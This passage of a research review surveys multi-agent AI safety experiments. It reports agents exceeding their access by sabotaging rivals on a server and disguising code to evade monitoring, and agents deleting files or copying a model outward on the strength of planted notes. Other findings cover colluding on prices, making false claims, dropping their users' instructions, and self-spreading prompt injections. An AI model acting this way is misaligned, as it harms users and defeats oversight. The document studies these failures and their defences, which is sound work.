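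Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost completely immune, even to new messages evolved against the warning. Warned agents also often persuaded the infected one to delete the message. Agents with a task of their own were less susceptible than idle ones, mainly because infected agents got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. On a simulated social network, the same search found no message that spread through posts alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found several attempts to spread messages, but none was very successful. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. More capable models are not always safer. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to the action messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune.

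OpenAI disclosed similar findings in September 2026. Its automated attack system found prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files, with no effect outside simulated tools (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). The susceptible models were relatively weak, according to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*). OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such text. This is a single-model defence, and the results of Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that it could work well against messages that openly ask for copies.

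### Notes left in memory and files

A warning against self-spreading ideas may be less useful against a note that contains no instruction to spread it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a bad goal that it could not yet act on because it lacked a tool, a permission or an occasion. They then started a fresh agent with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, in a setting where the action was possible. Only persistent memory connected the two agents. In one scenario, the first agent regarded a folder as dangerous but could not delete it, so it left a note. The second agent, whose task was to save some code changes, read the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating manuals.

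Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it explicitly, and in 18% when they described only what the first agent valued. With explicit goals, the rate ranged from 21% for Claude Opus 5 to 85% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When both agents had ordinary instructions, the second never took the harmful action. Testing the second agent alone in these scenarios would therefore have found nothing wrong.

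A weaker model can also mislead a stronger one. In a scenario about copying a model to an outside server, GPT-5.6 Sol made the copy in one of eight runs when the note came from another instance of itself, but in five of eight when it came from GPT-5 Mini. Notes can also remain effective for a long time. Das and colleagues ran 100 unrelated sessions between the first agent and the second, and in five of the eight cases where memory grew substantially, the note remained almost as effective as at the start. The notes that lost their effect had the most harmful goals. In one of those cases, an agent in an intervening session recognised the note as malicious and left a warning for later agents.

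Das and colleagues compared defences on 156 combinations of scenario and model. Without a defence, the goal got through in 71% of runs. Having another language model check each note before storing it reduced this to 34%. Removing the memory tool reduced it to 11%, with some goals still getting through because the first agent wrote them into ordinary files, which the second sometimes found. Over all scenarios, the checker cut success from 48% to 14% for clearly harmful actions, but only from 68% to 40% for actions that were wrong because of their context. For example, a note recommending gentler wording in emails looks like a useful lesson if the checker has no record that the user wants every email sent exactly as dictated.

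These rates are weak evidence of how often agents would do this unprompted, because the researchers searched for effective instructions separately for each model and scenario and supplied the opportunity to act. But they do support Redwood Research's point that ensuring a model is aligned when it leaves training won't necessarily catch misalignment that arises during deployment.

Das and colleagues suggest checking whether an action makes sense for the agent's current task, instead of judging every note. For example, saving code changes doesn't require deleting a folder of manuals. This check would still be a single-agent defence, and it could work without knowing who wrote the note or why. It would be less useful where the harmful action looks like a normal part of the task, as with the softened emails.

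### Deference to an orchestrator or a peer

An agent may follow a bad instruction because the content persuades it or because it trusts the sender. Most experiments don't separate these causes. The clearest evidence on trust comes from Papadopoulos and colleagues, who told some agents that they had joined a social network for agents. The compromised agents' messages then spread much less, even though they were delivered in the same way. The agents apparently trust a connected peer more by default than a stranger on a network.

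How often an infected agent spreads a message also depends on where it saved it. Many agents have a file that the software loads into their standing instructions at the start of each session. Agents that had saved the message in that file infected the next agent 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in another file, mostly because the latter didn't bring the message up at all. This suggests that operators should prevent agents from editing their own standing instructions, which doesn't require judging the content of messages.

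It is much less clear how far sub-agents defer to a compromised orchestrator, because these experiments tested pipelines, pairs and teams of equals. There are reasons to expect the problem to be worse with an orchestrator. A sub-agent's job is to do what the orchestrator assigns, so the orchestrator's instructions are not suspicious in themselves, and a tag naming the sender would only confirm that they came from the proper source. The orchestrator also talks to every sub-agent, so it doesn't need a self-copying message to reach them all. A compromised sub-agent could exploit this and reach the whole team in two steps by influencing the orchestrator first.

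### False reports and apparent consensus

A compromised agent can also do damage without giving instructions, by lying about facts that others need. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a listener that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict the honest ones. When the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 still decided correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

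This case was fairly easy for a careful listener because three scouts were honest and only one lied. Working out whom to believe would be much harder if a second scout told the same lies.

In Anthropic's other experiment, agents had to believe information that only one of them held in order to choose correctly. Groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two properties to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that should have reversed the decision. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task. Over 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17 to 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent that had all the facts was almost always right.

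Nobody lied in the hidden-profile task, but the result is relevant to compromised agents. An attacker could try to mislead such a group by making a false claim look like common knowledge, for example by getting several agents to repeat it. The repetitions would look like independent support even if they all came from one source, so some researchers have tried removing repeated false claims from conversations.

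Making agents more sceptical across the board would help with the lying scout but hurt in the hidden-profile task. For a simple illustration, suppose the shared evidence favours option A over option B by four to one. Then one agent reports a new fact. If B is right, an honest agent would certainly find this fact, but if A is right, it would find it only one time in twenty. A liar would report it either way. If t is the listener's trust, meaning the probability it assigns to the agent being honest, the report multiplies the odds in favour of B by

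1 / (0.05t + 1 − t).

With t = 0.9, this is about 6.9, which is enough to outweigh the shared evidence, so the listener switches to B. With t = 0.7, it is about 3.0, and the listener stays with A. Reducing trust from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore protects the listener if the agent is lying but does harm if the agent has found something important, and the listener can't tell which is true from the report itself.

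Mythos 5 did better than the other models at both tasks, so the conflict is not absolute. A model that is better at judging which source to trust can improve on both, and developers can work on that ability one model at a time. But exposing the lying scout depends on overlapping reports, and there are none when only one agent knows the decisive fact. People often deal with this problem through institutions. Anthropic mentions reputations, which discourage lying, and courts, which discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents mostly lack anything equivalent, and building it would mean changing how they interact.

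### Traits carried by unrelated text

Reading agents' messages would be of little use if one agent could influence others through text with no visible connection to the effect. Something like this happens in small models. Qwen2.5-7B becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal when its instructions tell it to love the number 613. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences would pass along a chain of six agents. They tried every three-digit number, kept the ten that worked best for each of ten animals, and told the first agent to favour one of those numbers and spread its enthusiasm. They discarded the conversations that mentioned the animal, which made up fewer than 1% of the total.

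The chosen numbers raised the rate at which the first agent named lions 427-fold on average, and the last agent's rate threefold, compared with an agent that had had no conversation. But conversations about random numbers also raised the rate. Compared with random numbers, the chosen numbers raised it about 20-fold on average in the first agent and twofold in the last. Weckbecker and colleagues could distinguish the effect at the end of the chain from chance for only three of the ten animals.

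The effect on truthfulness was tiny. Weckbecker and colleagues tested three agents in a chain on 684 questions about common misconceptions. The third agent answered 74.2% correctly after conversations about numbers that had made the first agent more truthful, and 73.8% after conversations about numbers that had made the first agent less truthful. The model scored 78.7% without any conversation, so talking about numbers at all lowered the score by roughly ten times as much as the choice of number changed it.

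The links between numbers and traits are also specific to a model, so a group running on several models should be harder to influence in this way. It is unclear why these links exist. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) tested an association between numbers and animals that had appeared in Llama models and did not find it in Qwen models after correctly scoring numbers that span several tokens. A cruder scoring method had produced a false positive. This doesn't invalidate the counts of Weckbecker and colleagues, who measured the agents' actual answers, but it is a reason not to expect the same effect elsewhere.

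Training on another model's output is a more worrying route of influence than conversation. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a hidden behavioural trigger and a tendency to hack passed from one model to another through such training, although the effect was sensitive to the exact setup. A developer who trains new models on the output of old agents could therefore pass a fault on to the new ones, even if the two never exchange a message.

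### When influence spreads and when it dies out

Whether an influence takes over a group depends on how many new agents each converted agent converts in turn. Epidemiologists call this number R:

R = contacts × chance of adoption.

Suppose each converted agent contacts 8 others, and each of them adopts the idea with a chance of 0.2. Then R, the average number of agents each one converts, is 1.6. One compromised agent leads to an average of 1.6 others in the first generation, 2.6 in the second and about 10 in the fifth. If a safeguard halves the chance to 0.1, R falls to 0.8. Each generation is then smaller than the last on average, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents, including the first. Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same rule, that a message tends to spread if agents have more than 1/p contacts, where p is the chance of adoption. Two contacts are enough at their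 rate of 55%, while about six are needed at 17%.

A defence therefore doesn't have to be perfect or cover every agent. If R is 1.6, making a random 38% of the agents immune brings R just below 1, which also protects most of the others. This is a strong argument for single-agent defences in small or loosely connected groups.

A few tests can give a misleading estimate of R, however. Even when R is 1.6, about 30% of outbreaks die out by chance if the eight contacts respond independently, so a couple of runs without any spread are weak evidence of a low R. Averages can also mislead, especially when all the agents are copies of one model. An adoption rate of 0.1 might mean that every message has a one-in-ten chance of working on each agent, or that one message in ten works on every copy and the rest work on none. With eight contacts, R is 0.8 in the first case. In the second, the successful message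 has an R of 8, and an attacker who can test messages in advance will find it.

Agents on a shared board must reject bad suggestions much more reliably. If 500 agents read each post, the chance of adoption must fall below 1 in 500 to keep R below 1. If the agents reject 99% of bad suggestions, R is still 5. Growth does slow, as in Lee and Tiwari's town, but only after most readers have adopted the idea. According to Redwood Research, the board in the Hugging Face incident, where agents recruited their peers, had more than 1,000 users, who sent over 70,000 messages and files.

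Defending each agent separately can be enough if agents have few contacts, a compromised agent's influence must pass through several others before it does harm, and each agent can recognise that influence from its own context. Messages that include a request to copy them often meet these conditions, and a warning or some training may well stop them. Instructions to do something that the current task plainly doesn't call for may also meet these conditions.

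The defence is not enough if a single converted agent can do serious harm, because R describes only the spread after the first conversion. It is also unlikely to be enough if an orchestrator or a board reaches hundreds of agents at once, or if an agent can't tell that a report is false without knowing what others have seen. In a large group, reducing contacts may be easier than perfecting the agents. Dividing a board of 500 readers into separate boards of 8 raises the tolerable chance of adoption from 0.002 to 0.125, a limit that far from perfect models can meet.

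## Experiments in which no agent is compromised

A group of agents can go wrong even if nobody has tampered with any of them. To test for this, researchers give the same job to a single agent and to a team running on the same model, then compare the results. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with acting ethically.

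### A consultancy and a software team

In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy answered a client's request for a business strategy. Shen and colleagues modelled each request on conduct that a US federal agency had penalised, such as discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed each other over several rounds, and one of them wrote the final proposal.

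The other two tasks were for a software team, in which a project manager split the work among coding agents that approved each other's code. One was to build a program that recommends 50 news articles from a collection where false articles tend to get more views. The other was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

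Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics. The ethics scale used principles adapted from Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its models should behave, so a low score means a team departed from Anthropic's own standard. The software tasks needed no graders, because views and cost per patient determined the business score, and the shares of false articles and missed sepsis cases determined the ethics score. The table shows how much higher or lower the teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two Claude models.

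| Task | Opus 4.1, business | Opus 4.1, ethics | Opus 4.5, business | Opus 4.5, ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents in all three settings. One client was a bank whose most profitable borrowers were often low-income or minority households that extended their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested clearer terms and financial education instead, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and preparing a business justification in case regulators objected. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

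To make the comparison fairer, Shen and colleagues gave the single consultant the list of roles and asked it to simulate a discussion among them, so role-playing alone probably doesn't explain the gap. They gave the lone programmer extra iterations because it had more to do. Single agents refused more often, and refusals earned nearly full marks for ethics, but excluding them only narrowed the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. Human raters who didn't know which system had written a proposal gave single agents 0.72 on average and teams 0.38. The raters were crowdworkers, so their scores reflect ordinary rather than expert judgement, and each proposal had only one rater.

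The teams' business advantage in the consultancy is less convincing. The grading instructions penalised proposals for switching from the client's problem to a more ethical one, and rewarded aggressive deadlines. An agent that rejected part of the client's aim would therefore lose business points almost automatically.

### How the teams lost sight of ethics

The transcripts suggest two causes. One is that sub-agents miss constraints on the whole job, because anything the manager leaves out of a sub-task tends to get lost. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those assigned financial projections or web searches just did their part. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while most teams relied on the language model alone.

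In one software team, an agent wrote in the documentation that the system minimised misinformation, while another wrote code that put the articles most likely to be false at the top of the ranking. As a result, 88% of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20% when a single agent wrote the program. This looks more like a bug than a choice to favour profit, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that failures of capability can show up as failures of alignment.

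The other cause is that agents with concerns failed to correct the rest. In the consultancy, agents focused on their own sub-tasks ignored emails that raised ethical objections, then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. Suppose a model working alone refuses an unethical job, and so blocks it, in 60% of runs. In a team of ten that carries on with whoever is willing, the job is blocked only if all ten refuse, which happens in just 0.6% of runs if the agents decide independently. Copies of one model don't decide independently, so the real effect is smaller, but a single refusal is still no longer enough to stop the work.

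Code review didn't help much either. One agent asked a colleague to approve a plan that maximised misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the plan without mentioning the inconsistency. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve whatever passed.

The gap doesn't seem to depend on how the teams were structured. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies that varied in size, roles and lines of communication, and these differences had little effect. Telling some agents to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score, but the gap in the table arose without that instruction.

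### Whether better models close the gap

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task it made single agents and teams more cautious by the same amount, so the gap didn't change. Shen and colleagues found large gaps with another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but mostly none with two OpenAI models. This isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5 Mini often failed to format their emails correctly.

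*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer Claude models, found no steady improvement. Each team had a project manager and eight coders that could not message one another. In the sepsis task, programs written by teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in the news task, 3 points compared with 12 to 17 for the other models, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

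The sepsis figures need some interpretation because no agent could follow both of its explicit instructions, which were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that keeps to the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it catches at most half of the cases. Catching 95% costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect safety score.

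So the teams were not defying their instructions. But Mythos Preview overspent to save patients when it worked alone, so an operator who had tested only a single agent would have been badly wrong about what a team of the same model would do.

Srinivasan and colleagues attributed most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They used a language model to check the transcripts for whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it missed patients, and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in these three respects. This is a correlation, and it was much weaker in the news task.

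Experiments with the teams' structure give better evidence about the cause. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, worked better. Combined with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work, this brought the sepsis teams back to the level of single agents. The comparison included a single agent with extra safety instructions, so the improvement did not come just from reminding agents about safety.

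All these teams ran on a single Claude model. Neither study tested reviewers from another model family, which might be less likely to approve another agent's work or might have more trouble understanding it.

### The pull of the majority

Agents can also change one another's answers without dividing up any work. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues simulated groups of 50 copies of a model. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it which of two opinions each of the others held, and asked which it wanted to support. This is the conformity experiment that Großmann cites in arguing that alignment does not compose.

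Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. For nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]).

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning. In a large group, the balance of opinion stops changing when m = tanh[β(m + h)]. If β is above 1, the group can get stuck on the side that its members lean against, provided that h is smaller than

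√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. An agent with h = 0.2 chooses the first opinion 69% of the time when the others are evenly divided. Yet if a group of such agents starts mostly on the other side, it can stay there, with about 94% holding the second opinion. With h = 0.3, an agent facing an even split chooses the first opinion 77% of the time, and a group can no longer get stuck.

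For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, more than 60% of the opinion pairs were in the range where groups can get stuck, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Getting stuck still requires a push, because a group that starts evenly divided tends to follow its own leaning. The set-up also exaggerates conformity, because the agents had no memory and gave no reasons, which left them little information except the majority's opinion. Getting stuck is not always harmful either, since some of the topics are trivial, such as cats versus dogs.

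Groups can also settle, without any push, on an option that their members disfavour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words. They gain points if the words match and lose points otherwise, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. With the words "straight" and "gay", agents running on Meta's Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In other cases, interaction strengthened a preference or created one where individual agents had none.

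Group size mattered because early luck can decide the outcome in a small group, while in a large group luck averages out and a slight tendency in how agents respond to each other decides the result. Above a certain size, the same word won every time. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so a trial with ten agents may be a poor guide to a deployment with a thousand.

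Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated the groups from these probabilities instead of running thousands of language models. De Marzo and colleagues likewise used one agent's responses to different majorities to predict when groups would get stuck. In both studies, measurements on single agents were enough to predict the group's behaviour, but only because they covered every situation the group could put an agent in. An ordinary test, with no other agents in view, covers just one of those situations. Testing all of them is feasible for a choice between two words, but not for agents that write code.

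Neither study mixed models, and a mixed group's behaviour would be hard to predict. When agents chose between the words "her" and "his", groups running either of two models settled on "her" and groups running either of two others settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly identical preferences.

### Changing only the order of agents

In Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, four agents playing a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager judged 5,760 invented loan applications in turn. Each saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the group approved between 36% and 95% of the same applications, depending only on the order of the agents. With two models of about 70 billion parameters, approval rates varied by about 21 percentage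 points.

The agents' roles explain much of this. A risk manager has different priorities from a consumer advocate, and changing the order changes who speaks first and who has the last word. If all four had the same instructions, reordering them would change nothing. Bajaj and colleagues say that the roles' approval rates were much closer together when each worked alone, but they don't give those figures, so it is hard to tell how much the interaction added. They also ran each order only once. A higher approval rate isn't necessarily less safe, either.

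The paper's title also says that safety depends on interaction structure and "not on model scale or alignment". The results don't support this, because the effect of order was almost three times as large in the small model. Bajaj and colleagues argue that scale makes the problem worse because the large models' agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time. But copies of a capable model reading the same application might often agree without influencing each other.

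Having the four agents vote separately, with a fifth agent as judge, removed the effect of order but introduced another problem in the small model. There, the judge approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores. The large Llama model still distinguished between good and bad credit. An operator who has tested one arrangement of agents should therefore test again after rearranging them.

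### Links that do not use text

Agents normally exchange text, but in some experimental systems one model passes its internal numerical state directly to another, which saves time and tokens. A small trained network, called a link, translates between the two models. In *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026) trained such links on harmless mathematics problems and left the agents themselves unchanged. They then scored how far the groups complied with harmful requests, from 0 to 100.

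Replacing text with the link raised compliance from 4.4 to 31.1 in a pair of agents, from 3.2 to 31.7 in a chain of three, and from 12.5 to 20.8 in a group where two experts advised a third agent. In the pair, the probability that the agent answering the user began with a refusal was 0.82 when it worked alone, 0.84 when it received text, and 0.29 when it received input through the link. Forcing its answer to begin with "Sorry" reduced compliance from 31.1 to 1.6, so the agent could evidently still refuse, but the link made it less likely to start. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that training the link on mathematics rewarded completing tasks but not preserving refusals.

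This is the only experiment here that mixes model families, for example by having a Llama model send to a Qwen model. No model had more than 8 billion parameters. Its weakness is that the groups exchanging text received no training. Earlier research found that training a single model on harmless data can weaken its refusals, so the training may matter more than the interaction. Still, a developer who relied on tests of the unchanged agents would have missed the difference, and a filter that scans messages would have no messages to scan.

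### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice even without seeing each other's. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work in a shared code repository) the name "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible, so a test of one agent would find nothing wrong with it. Letting agents communicate doesn't necessarily prevent such overlap. When another group could talk and choose any project, over half the agents still built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

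Identical choices do more damage when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Persistent requests might have worked well if only one agent had made them.

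Identical instructions and starting times make such collisions more likely. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claudes. But many developers launch copies of one model with similar instructions, so the experiments are realistic for that case. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, though it says success would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate.

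### Agents with incompatible tasks

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of a model tasks that they could not all complete. Each copy had to rewrite the same program on the same server in a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times per model.

All the models quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its program report that it was written in a rival's language, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

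In 98% of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents eventually agreed to a truce. But most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. Successful agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They often left apologies, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

This is good evidence that developers can reduce conflict by improving the model, but it doesn't show that conflict disappears as models become more capable in general. Mythos models often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards, and Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. On a real server, they might do the damage before they make peace. Anthropic saw a similar mismatch between capability and cooperation when groups built a game together. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided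 conflicts mainly by rarely editing each other's files, while Sonnet 5 was the only model that shared files widely and still got most of its changes accepted.

Some truces also make it unclear whom the agents were serving. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers then gave up their users' instructions and handed over the program. Three people had asked for three different things, and the agents chose between these requests without consulting them, though this may well have been better than continuing to fight. The same readiness to agree can do harm elsewhere, as when agents in another of Anthropic's experiments fixed prices.

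The experiment has no simple single-agent baseline, since an agent alone on the server would have no other agent to sabotage. A useful comparison would be one agent whose work an ordinary script keeps undoing, which would show whether the sabotage is a response to other agents or to any obstacle. Anthropic doesn't report such a test, or one with groups of different models, which may find a truce harder to reach than copies that reason in the same way. The experiment also depended on giving all three agents enough access to lock each other out. Letting only one of them change the server would have prevented most of the sabotage, whichever model the agents used.

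## Experiments on collusion between agents

Collusion between agents can be harder to detect than the visible damage from a fight over a server, because a high price may be its only trace. Sellers might all charge the same high price because they agreed to, because each fears retaliation if it charges less, or because they are copies of one model and reason alike. They might also all charge the same low price because they are competing hard. An experiment has to distinguish these cases, partly because they call for different defences.

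### How to tell collusion from similar prices

An experimenter needs to know what price competition would produce. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for a product, and 100 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, provided it costs no more than 20. Competition pushes the price down to about 10, while a single owner of all four businesses would charge 20. A simple measure of how close a market is to a cartel is

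(p − c) / (m − c),

where p is the observed price, c is the competitive price and m is the price a single owner would charge. If all four sellers charge 18, the result is 0.8. If they all charge 10.01, it is 0.001. The prices match exactly in both markets, so matching alone is not evidence of collusion. The competitive price can also be higher than cost. If some customers prefer one seller's product or location, each seller can charge a little extra without colluding, and the experimenter has to work out c from the customers' preferences.

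A high price shows that competition has failed, but not why. The experimenter can test whether an agreement is responsible by removing the sellers' private channel. If the price falls towards 10, their messages were keeping it up. If it stays high, the sellers may be colluding tacitly or may just reason similarly. Removing every channel could be difficult, since Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that AI agents might hide messages to each other from human overseers.

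Tacit collusion relies on retaliation, so another test is to make one seller cut its price and see how the others respond. At a price of 18, each of the four sellers earns 200 per round. If one charges 15 for a single round, it serves every customer and earns 500, a gain of 300. Rivals that care only about their next round's profit would respond by charging 14.99. Rivals that want to punish the cut might charge 10 for two rounds, earning nothing themselves, and then return to 18. The seller that cut its price would lose 400 over those two rounds, more than the 300 it gained. Costly retaliation followed by a return to the high price is hard to explain without collusion.

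Economists used these methods on simpler software before language models could run a business. *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that learned to set prices by trial and error. The programs could not exchange messages, but their prices settled above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that language-model sellers that could see each other's prices also set prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

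### Sellers with and without a private channel

In August 2026, Anthropic published results from a pricing game with three to eight sellers. Each seller paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. In the first round, one seller wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would sell what. By round 3, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

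The sellers' agreement on a minimum price is strong evidence of explicit collusion, even without a measured competitive price, because competing sellers have no reason to agree on a minimum. It is not evidence that they disobeyed instructions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites Anthropic's work as showing that agents colluded despite instructions not to, but Anthropic describes no such instruction. The experiment therefore does not show how the sellers would have behaved if their owners had told them to compete.

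Anthropic also removed all direct communication between the sellers. They then matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic describes as collusion. The pricing theory allows for collusion without direct communication, but sellers that compete fiercely over identical goods also match prices to the penny, just above cost. Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were, how many times it ran the game, or what happened when a seller undercut the others. Without at least the price level, the result is only weak evidence of tacit collusion.

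### Copies that think alike

Copies of one model can also arrive at the same price without any agreement between them. If a model tends to add 50% to its costs, eight copies with costs of 10 will all charge 15, even if none of them can see the others' prices. Copies that know they are copies could reach the cartel price. A seller that expects the others to choose the same price it does will earn the most by choosing the cartel price, even if there is no threat of punishment for undercutting.

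Thinking alike doesn't always help agents cooperate. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The agents could talk to each other, and they all settled on the same strategy, then betrayed each other at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. An observer who saw only that their choices were similar might have concluded they had coordinated.

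An experimenter could replace some of the copies with models from other developers. The table shows the expected result in a market with high prices, depending on what keeps them high.

| Cause of the high price | Without a private channel | After one seller undercuts | With different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement in messages | Price falls | Sellers complain, retaliate or renegotiate | Price can stay high if the models can talk |
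| Tacit threat of retaliation | Price stays high | Rivals retaliate, then return to the high price | Price can stay high if the models all retaliate |
| Copies thinking alike | Price stays high | Rivals don't retaliate | Prices move apart |

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) cites, in its review of earlier work, a finding by Keppo and colleagues (2026) that collusion between pricing agents weakens when the agents differ as much as they usually do in real markets. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't explain why copies of the same model collude more. Different models might reason differently, or they might all aim for a high price but have trouble agreeing on one. Testing copies that cannot see any rival's price would help to separate these explanations. If they still charge the same high price, the threat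 of retaliation cannot be the cause, because none of them would notice a rival's price cut.

Customers pay the same whether agents coordinate on a high price or copies of one model each choose it independently, but the difference matters for choosing a defence. Blocking messages or hiding rivals' prices wouldn't stop the copies from doing this. Requiring competitors to use different models might help, but it wouldn't stop those models from agreeing on prices by email.

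### A year of emails between vending businesses

Different models propose such deals. Much of the evidence comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Usually four agents each run a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day in fees, orders stock from suppliers and sets its own prices. Agents can see their competitors' prices and stock, send each other money or goods, and write private emails. They are told to run the business profitably, but are given no instructions for or against deception or collusion.

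Li and colleagues analysed all 2,583 emails between agents in 20 of these simulations, which involved 13 models from several developers. A language model classified each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. They labelled 325 emails (12.6%) as misaligned. These came from all 20 simulations and from 74.7% of agent-runs (one agent's part in one simulation).

Those figures cover all misaligned emails, not just collusion. Only about 21% of the misaligned emails involved collusion, or about 68 emails, which is less than 3% of all emails. About 65% made false factual claims, and the rest were manipulation or threats. Misaligned emails other than false claims appeared in 17 of the 20 simulations, but this count still includes manipulation and threats.

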